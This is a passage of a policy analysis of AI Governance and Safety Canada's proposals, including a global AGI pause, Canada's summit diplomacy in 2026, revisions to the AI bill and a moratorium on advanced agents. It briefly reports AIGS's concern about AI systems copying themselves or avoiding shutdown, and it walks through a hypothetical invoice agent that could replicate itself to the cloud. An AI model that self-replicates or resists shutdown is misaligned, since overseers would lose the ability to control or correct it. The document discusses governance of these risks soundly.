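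Tessari L'Allié went further in January 2026, when Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois questioned him at the ethics committee. Thériault said Anthropic's chief executive had recently estimated that we understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work internally, and asked why governments should not focus on negotiating a global ban. Tessari L'Allié replied that if people see a crisis coming and have no technical way to avoid it, they have to try to keep the technology from being created. He said that if companies in downtown Montreal were developing a nuclear technology that endangered everyone nearby, nobody would talk about balancing safety against other goals, and the government would send in the police. For AI, he added, every country would have to take part.

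Thériault then asked whether a global agreement could quickly become a global ban. "Yes," Tessari L'Allié answered, in the official translation from French. "It could at least provide a break."

The ban he described would last until people know how to build such systems safely. He did not say who would decide when that has happened, which is likely to be among the hardest things to negotiate.

### The summits

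Governments already hold a series of AI summits, but AIGS thinks it has gone wrong. At the first, held in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, the participating countries signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The white paper counts Canada's signature among the country's most forward-looking steps. The 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris concentrated on economic opportunity, and AIGS complains that it relegated the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, to a side event. *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, a petition addressed to Canada's delegation to the next summit, quotes the MIT professor Max Tegmark as saying "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley".

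AIGS therefore asked Canada to start global talks on AGI and host a summit by early 2026. Canada does not appear to have done so. The big summit of those months was India's AI Impact Summit, which the University of Waterloo's *India-Canada AI Dialogue 2026* (2026), a report on a preparatory event in Toronto, dates to 16–20 February. "Safety" was again missing from the name, and the petition urged Canada's delegation to press for binding safety standards at the summit. AIGS evidently did not get the talks it wanted there, because less than three weeks later Tessari L'Allié was still asking Canada, before the industry committee, to convene them and lay the groundwork for a treaty.

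Canada already took part in international meetings on AI. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies at Évian in France and the United Nations brought all 193 member states to Geneva to discuss AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). AIGS wanted governments to discuss a different subject, AGI itself, including whether to build it.

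### Would the United States and China sign?

The first premise is close to official policy in several countries. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which six governments signed in November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But the premise fits Canada better than the United States. Duvenaud pointed out that all the important AGI labs are basically American, so the US government could do a lot alone if it wanted to. In June 2026 it stopped the release of an Anthropic model, as BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* noted. Canada doesn't have that option, though the United States would still have to worry about Chinese labs.

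The white paper itself raises a difficulty for the second premise by warning of "a potentially decisive first-mover advantage" for whoever builds AGI and uses it to stop rivals. Leaders who believe that nobody can control AGI have good reason to end the race, but those who believe that their own labs will manage it have good reason to try to win. A treaty therefore depends on what Washington and Beijing believe about control, and being exposed to a danger does not by itself convince them that it is real. Mr. Saini, a Liberal, told Tessari L'Allié in January that he did not think the United States, China and Russia cared about anything as long as they were the superpower. Tessari L'Allié replied that they were vulnerable to AI too, and that "That's where our opening is".

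Donald Trump has shown how narrow that opening can be. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). The same article reports that France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, objected for a different reason, saying that calls to slow down serve the interests of American AI companies. A pause would tend to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead, so Beijing will probably share his suspicion.

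Even willing governments would have to check on each other. The white paper concedes that a global pause would need cooperation, verification and enforcement "never seen before in human history". Thériault raised this problem with Tessari L'Allié, saying that countries can see nuclear weapons but AI is a black hole. In reply, Tessari L'Allié talked about why countries are racing but did not explain how inspectors would know whether one of them had stopped. Later in the hearing, he said that it is "really hard to monitor what's going on in AI". He was talking about domestic regulation, but monitoring is even harder between rival countries. Just Security, a law and policy publication, also concludes that managing the risk from AGI will ultimately take a treaty, and calls the prospect highly challenging.

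The third premise depends on a crisis that is frightening enough to change minds in both capitals but mild enough that people can still act afterwards. If the first real crisis is a permanent loss of control, a finished treaty will be useless.

Preparing early nonetheless has a good precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 turned a modest, ten-year-old forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and coordinates its rules. Carney later chaired it. The crisis created the political will, and governments could build on the existing forum. But the board's standards are not legally binding, and a treaty to halt AGI would require much more of its members.

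### Is Canada the right country?

Canada has a reasonable claim to lead the talks. John Kirton of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto argues that Canada has led the G7's work on AI since it hosted the 2018 summit in Charlevoix. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* credits Canadian researchers with much of the science behind modern AI and notes that Canada produced the first national AI strategy, in 2017.

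It also notes that American companies turned most of that science into products. Canada is less threatening because it is unlikely to build AGI, but for the same reason it has little to offer or withhold. It also depends on the United States, one of the two parties it would have to bring together. Tessari L'Allié told the ethics committee that Canada gets most of its computing power from American data centres, and that its economy would suffer badly if the United States cut it off. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, compared with the C$2 billion that the Canadian government has committed to computing. Canada is also in a trade war with the United States. It would therefore have to consider retaliation before pressing Washington on anything, and Beijing has reason to doubt its neutrality.

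For these reasons, others want Canada to build a coalition. A neutral broker relies on both rivals' trust to bring them together and suggest terms, while a bargaining coalition relies on its size. Its members pool what the great powers want from them, such as markets or talent, and demand a say in return. Duvenaud told the industry committee that a coalition of middle powers, influential states that are not superpowers, could in principle be large enough that the United States and China "would have to give it a seat at the table".

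Several people took a similar view at a June 2026 meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa, which BetaKit attended under rules that kept speakers anonymous. They wanted middle powers to create an authority over AI companies, separate from both superpowers. One policy adviser said that if Carney alone called for a pause, "nothing would happen", because Canada did not have the chips to bargain with. An advocate just back from California said many people working on the most advanced models were worried about the speed of development and wanted middle powers to step in.

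Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, asked the ethics committee for a coalition to prepare an international ban on superintelligence. He cited two precedents. In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the conferences that followed influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's views on nuclear weapons. After Dolly the sheep was cloned in 1996, Japan and the United Kingdom banned human cloning, and many other countries followed their example.

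Neither case is a close match for AI. Pugwash shows that rivals can benefit from meeting in Canada, but three decades passed before Gorbachev came to power, and AIGS thinks the world may have only months. The cloning bans spread quickly because no country expected cloned babies to help it win a war or enrich its economy. But Tessari L'Allié told the same committee that the United States and China want AI for military and economic power.

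AIGS mixes the two models, neutral broker and coalition builder. Its white paper calls Canada an "ideal neutral broker", while in January the AIGS founder spoke of creating alliances. If Canada organises other countries to put pressure on Washington, it will find it hard to present itself there as neutral, though a coalition could draft the treaty and leave the mediation to someone else. The coalition looks like the better option for now, because it would give Canada some of the leverage it lacks and can begin without the superpowers' consent.

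### What happened in 2026

The government has moved towards a coalition, but not always one led by Canada. At the Évian summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI risk, and BetaKit, citing CNBC, reported that Carney agreed the United States could lead one. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* that Cohere's Aidan Gomez, who was also there, described a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies". That would leave out China, which AIGS needs in the treaty talks.

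| 2026 | Event | Canada's part |
|---|---|---|
| June | G7 leaders meet AI company heads at Évian | Took part |
| September | US-China dialogue on AI | None |
| 18 September | Ministers from like-minded countries meet on AI safety | Led |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Joined |
| From September | Proposal for a technology stability board | Led, with others |
| 13 October | Renewed AI security partnership with the UK | Equal partner |
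| 9 November | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Joined |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | None |

Canada came closest to leading with the "technology stability board", which Carney proposed in September and modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, took the idea to the G7 and said the board would evaluate AI models before their release (BNN Bloomberg). He had already convened the ministers' meeting on 18 September, the nearest Canada came to hosting the talks AIGS had asked for. But Solomon was reluctant to claim leadership. When reporters asked whether Canada would lead the effort to create the board, he said no one country was trying to take credit. A week later he answered a similar question by pointing to domestic legislation and to C$150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada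 working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). The board was still only a proposal on 3 December, when Solomon said countries needed to set it up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

In other efforts, Canada was one of several participants. Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, released at the UN in September. It appears to be the appeal described in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), in which more than 20 leaders sought mandatory safety testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution. The United States rejected any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

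The October agreement with the United Kingdom builds on one from 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) lists information sharing on the risks of the most advanced models, possible staff exchanges and joint work on standards. The Canadian safety institute signed a memorandum with its South Korean counterpart in July, as Khan (2026) reported in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*. These technical arrangements between friendly countries are useful, but they do not restrict what anyone may build.

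The Paris Call is closer to what AIGS wants, because it lists loss of control among the risks that signatories should evaluate. The companies that signed agreed to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong. But BetaKit's Josh Scott reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Like Carney's board, the Call belongs to the mildest of the white paper's four approaches, shaping what labs do. The four civil-society signatories included Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, but not AIGS. The official accounts do not credit AIGS with any of these moves.

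In September, Axios reported, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. These talks lend some support to AIGS's second and third premises, since both governments evidently see a shared danger and the announcement came during a month of public alarm about AI. They count against the fourth, because neither side needed Canada to bring them together. AIGS could still reply that someone has to turn such talks into a treaty.

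Carney approached Beijing himself, meeting Xi on 17 November and calling for global coordination on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the next day. He warned that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk", according to a Euronews headline (2026). This was the closest he came to acting as the broker AIGS wants. He reportedly suggested ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, but the Canadian summary of his meeting with Xi included no mechanism or timetable for the cooperation the two leaders had agreed to strengthen (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

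## What AIGS asks for at home: regulation, innovation and preparedness

AIGS accepts that Canadian law cannot stop a foreign lab from building AGI, but it wants the government to act at home. Its first big effort concerned the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. AIDA would have required developers of "high-impact" AI systems to reduce the risks of harm and biased output. The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* reported that AIDA covered physical, psychological and economic damage to individuals, and that critics thought it neglected harm to groups.

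### Rewriting the AI bill

ChatGPT came out five months after the bill. In a 3 November 2023 brief to the industry committee, AIGS Canada (2023) said the government had designed AIDA for narrow tools such as facial recognition, and recommended a thorough rewrite that would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | AIGS's example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Systems that can design weapons of mass destruction | Banned until proved safe |
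| High risk, general purpose | Chatbots that can write malware or push users to suicide | Licences, audits, incident reports, public consultation before release |
| High risk, single purpose | Algorithms that help decide who gets a job or goes to jail | The duties already in the bill |
| Moderate or low risk | Netflix recommendations | Exempt by default |

Besides weapons, the top tier included systems capable of what AIGS calls unacceptable behaviours, such as copying themselves or avoiding shutdown. It also included any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, roughly what AIGS thought OpenAI had used for GPT-4, because nobody could reliably predict what larger models would be able to do. Anyone who possessed such a system, or tried to, could go to prison. A new commission could lift the ban case by case, but only for systems shown beyond reasonable doubt to be safe and in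 the public interest.

AIGS modelled this commission on Canada's nuclear safety regulator and wanted it to have at least 50 staff and the power to make its own rules. It also wanted the law to cover government, political parties and AI models that developers release without a finished product around them. It compared leaving out such models to exempting computers from a computer law if they came without a screen and keyboard.

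Others thought the bill was beyond repair. Barry Sookman, a privacy lawyer, told the committee later that month that it failed to protect the public and hindered innovation, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told* (2023). OpenMedia, a digital rights group, published recommendations that the government redraft it after broad public consultation. AIGS would also have preferred a separate bill and long consultations, but it urged MPs to fix this one because it thought Canadians could not wait for another.

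Champagne then proposed amendments, and AIGS became more willing to compromise. AIGS Canada's *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations* (2024) praised his plan to put the risk categories in a schedule, a list attached to the law that regulators could update, and preferred this to AIGS's own four fixed tiers. But his schedule listed only uses of AI, such as hiring. AIGS wanted it to list capabilities too, because a system that modifies itself or deceives people can be dangerous in the laboratory, before anyone has chosen a use for it. AIGS also asked for a named person in each company to be legally liable.

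None of this became law, because the bill died in January 2025 when Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended. AIGS was right that a replacement would take a long time. The federal government has since introduced narrower bills on privacy and online safety, but in a consultation paper published after June 2026 it was still asking whether AI in general needed more rules.

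### The bear cub

By January 2026 Tessari L'Allié sounded much less keen on legislation. At the ethics committee, the Liberal MP Gurbux Saini asked him whether effective AI governance enables or constrains innovation. He replied that a good rule for today's AI might be out of date by next month, and that his white paper did not "openly call for much new regulation". He compared today's AI to a bear cub. A government can write a law to prevent scratches and bites, he said, but if the law takes five years to pass, the bear will be a full-grown grizzly and people will need different protection.

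He therefore wanted to give existing regulators, such as the Privacy Commissioner, the money and powers to apply the laws they already have. Human rights law, for instance, can protect people from biased algorithms. This is sensible because a law against discrimination concerns what happens to people, so it does not go out of date when the technology changes.

The history of AIDA supports his point about delay. But the bear argument counts only against rules written for today's products. A government could instead write a law now for future, more powerful AI, or one that regulators can update, as AIGS urged in 2024. Saini's question also remains open, since an up-to-date rule can still drive investment away.

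Tessari L'Allié did want a few simple new rules. He said no Canadian law will stop a teenager in a Russian basement from making a deepfake, but Canada can require Google to take deepfakes down quickly as a condition of operating in the country. He also wanted companies to label AI output in a way people would recognise instinctively, perhaps by the colour of the text or a background tone in a recording. He admitted that someone could remove the label by photographing the text. A labelling rule would at least let the authorities act against people they caught using unlabelled AI.

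ISED's consultation paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, also warns that hidden marks in AI-written text are still easy to remove, and that people may ignore labels that appear everywhere or assume that anything without one is real. Labels therefore help honest companies and their customers more than they help catch fraudsters.

On liability, Tessari L'Allié said developers should remain responsible for their models after release because they understand the models best. That is fairer than blaming a teenager who uses a chatbot, but other companies often build products on a developer's model. ISED describes a Toronto car dealership whose chatbot, "Quinn", offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car without disclosing it was a machine. The dealership tried to withdraw the offer and honoured it only after the customer went to the media. The dealership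 seems at least as responsible as the developer, because it chose to let a chatbot negotiate.

### Preparing for disruption

Most of AIGS's other domestic requests would help Canada cope with AI that it cannot control. In the white paper, Tessari L'Allié asks the government to build computing capacity in Canada, diversify supply chains, protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks and prepare for mass job losses. Dugan O'Neil of Simon Fraser University told the industry committee in March 2026 that Canada was the only G7 country without a public supercomputer in the world's top 30.

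Job losses would hurt the federal budget because people who lose their jobs stop paying income tax and start needing help. The white paper suggests exploring a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but does not estimate the cost or say which taxes would pay for it.

In March Tessari L'Allié added more urgent security measures. He wanted Ottawa to work with AI companies, data centres and internet providers to find out which AI agents are active on Canadian networks. Security agencies would develop ways to contain and shut down dangerous ones, and governments would rehearse for large attacks, failed communications and infrastructure shutdowns. Most of this would be useful even if AGI never arrived, since criminals already use AI to break into computers. Monitoring agents through internet providers could mean monitoring their users, and he did not say what privacy limits he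 would set.

AIGS wants a permanent task force on AGI, chaired by the Prime Minister, to coordinate these measures. It would involve key ministers, opposition leaders and provincial premiers, and would reconsider projects that AGI is likely to disrupt. Tessari L'Allié told the industry committee there was a legitimate case that AI is a bigger deal than COVID, and that the government should be "dropping everything and working in AI mode". When the Conservative Raquel Dancho asked Duvenaud for his best argument for the task force, he said that he had not thought much about it, but that the government would need experts on call.

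There is a good case for a central body, because AI affects defence, jobs and health care, and no single minister can direct all three. Dropping everything else is harder to justify, because AIGS's own timelines are uncertain. A Prime Minister could chair the body without setting aside the rest of the government's work, and could devote more time to it if the danger became clearer.

### From an open question to a moratorium

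AIGS seems to have moved quickly toward calling for a pause on AI. Tessari L'Allié told MPs in January 2024 that its first white paper, from October 2023, had five categories of action, none of them a pause. The October 2025 white paper left open whether to pause. On 9 March 2026, he asked the industry committee for "an immediate moratorium on the latest generation of AI agents".

AIGS had already asked for a moratorium in its brief on AIDA, only a month after the first white paper. The moratorium would have covered systems with unacceptable capabilities and all models above AIGS's computing limit. In March, Tessari L'Allié said his request applied the same recommendations. He said agents had improved sharply since December and that systems with the capabilities AIGS wanted to ban now existed.

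The request still seems to conflict with his statement, six weeks earlier, that AIGS sought little new regulation, and with the white paper's advice to "harness existing AI". These positions would be consistent if AIGS wants few rules for ordinary uses of AI and a ban on a small set of dangerous capabilities. The four tiers fit this reading, since they would have exempted most AI systems in Canada and forbidden the worst. In January, too, Tessari L'Allié listed capabilities to prohibit at the hearing where he compared AI to a bear cub. AIGS no longer emphasises the middle of its 2023 scheme, which was licences and audits for general-purpose AI.

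Agents make this division hard to apply, because a useful system can also have a forbidden capability. Suppose an accounting firm has an agent that processes invoices. It runs on the firm's own server, but it can install software and rent space from cloud companies, so it could copy itself elsewhere, though it never has.

Under the 2023 brief, the agent would be illegal because of what it can do, and the firm's owner could go to prison for having it. If the law banned only unauthorised copying, the firm could keep its agent, but the authorities might not find out about a copy until it was out of reach. A third option is to allow the agent if tests show that it cannot copy itself beyond machines the firm has approved. That would mean bringing back something like AIGS's licences, with inspectors to check the tests.

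The third option is the most sensible of these, but the March moratorium would not allow it because it would apply to a whole generation of agents, including those that businesses were using safely. Tessari L'Allié did not define "latest generation" or say what would end the halt. If AIGS kept its 2023 standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, the ban might last for many years, since Anthropic had found that it could not prove its own models safe.

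### Would it hurt innovation?

One objection is that companies will leave. Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc pointed out in March that large AI companies had said they would move to the United States if Europe restricted them too much. In June, a witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that if talent, capital and products went elsewhere, the result "would not be safer AI in Canada", only less Canadian participation.

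This argument is stronger against rules on building AI than against rules on selling it. A lab can move its researchers to California, but it must still follow Canadian law if it wants Canadian customers. The same witness thought some American state laws would be useful in Canada and would not unduly burden companies, which have to comply with them in their main market anyway. Canada could therefore copy widely used rules on labels or incident reports without adding much to companies' burden. The same would not be true of a moratorium that Canada imposed alone.

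Others worry that Canada is already behind. Only 12.2% of its businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. That rose to 19.2% a year later, according to ISED's consultation paper. ISED's new strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, reports that 78% of firms that do not use AI see no benefit from it for their goods or services, and ranks Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. Canada has had no general AI law throughout this period, so regulation can hardly be the main cause of slow adoption, and rules that made AI more trustworthy might even increase it. A halt to the newest agents would be different, because it would take away tools that firms had found useful.

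AIGS concedes the third objection, that a ban in one country does not stop labs in another. A Canadian moratorium would reduce the number of risky agents running in Canada, but agents abroad could still attack Canadian networks. Tessari L'Allié noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said they would pause if other companies did the same. A ban in Canada alone would not meet that condition. It might set an example for other countries, but it would burden Canadian firms immediately, and the benefit would depend on what others did.

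### Asking the public

AIGS says the public should help decide what happens with AI through nationwide consultations, which it calls a national conversation. In January Tessari L'Allié told the ethics committee that one question to ask is whether, if machines can do essentially all work, society should automate everything or keep some jobs for people. He pointed out that many people get their sense of self from their work.

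In March he left the national conversation out of his opening list of priorities. When Ste-Marie asked about it, he said Canadians still had a few years to discuss jobs, and suggested the country's debate on euthanasia as a model. He thought safety was too complex and moving too fast for such a discussion, and said the government needs to "act first to protect the public and explain later, unfortunately".

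This is a problem for an organization that bases much of its case on consent. AIGS objects that AI companies are transforming people's lives without asking them, and said in its 2023 brief that no other industry is allowed to cause such disruption without a social mandate. A government that banned widely used tools without consulting anyone would also be making a large decision for the public.

He could reply that the two decisions differ, because people can reverse a temporary halt but perhaps not a loss of control. A short halt would also preserve the public's chance to choose. That is a fair defence of emergency action if the halt is temporary. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, cabinet can act quickly but must put its declaration of an emergency to a vote in Parliament and hold an inquiry afterwards. Tessari L'Allié proposed no expiry date or vote for the moratorium. Opposition leaders on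 the task force could provide some scrutiny, but that would not replace an expiry date or a vote.

### What Ottawa chose

AIGS wanted action on its white paper by the third quarter of 2026. Carney launched the government's own plan, AI for All, on 4 June, and the transparency consultation followed.

| AIGS's request | What the government did or proposed |
|---|---|
| AGI task force chaired by the Prime Minister | An advisory task force of 28 experts in 2025 |
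| Ban on deepfakes | A law against non-consensual sexual deepfakes, now passed |
| AI labels | A bill requiring social media companies to label realistic fakes; consultation on wider measures |
| Ban on unacceptable capabilities | Consultation on ways to track AI agents |
| Canadian computing capacity | A public supercomputer by 2031 |
| Preparation for job and tax losses | AI training, up to 90,000 jobs and placements for young people, and monitoring of AI's effects on work |
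| National conversation | A 30-day consultation in 2025 with more than 11,300 responses |

The government has gone furthest on deepfakes, labels and computing, which also have support from people who do not share AIGS's fears about AGI. The government's expert task force is not much like the one AIGS wanted. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* describes a group that would consult its networks and make recommendations as part of a 30-day "national sprint".

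AI for All also provides some money for safety, including C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government promises to work with the leading AI companies to protect critical systems from advanced AI, which is close to AIGS's request for stronger defences. But the strategy's main aim is to get more people using AI. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* put the spending on wider use and AI literacy at more than C$2 billion.

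AIGS and the government are planning for very different futures. AIGS wants Ottawa to prepare for mass unemployment and falling tax revenue, while the government aims to create 250,000 AI-related jobs and add C$200 billion in economic growth over five years. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), sets a goal of 60% business adoption by 2034, seven years after the white paper's tentative date for AGI. The announcement does not mention AGI or loss of control.

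AIGS and the government disagree most directly over agents. Three months after Tessari L'Allié asked for a moratorium on the newest agents, the government promised every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents". The transparency consultation raises some of his concerns, warning that agents can exceed their instructions and that it is hard to tell which agent did what. But it leaves open whether the government should add anything to what companies and standards bodies are already doing. It asks Canadians whether they are worried about AI agents and who should disclose their use, but not whether anyone should build AGI.
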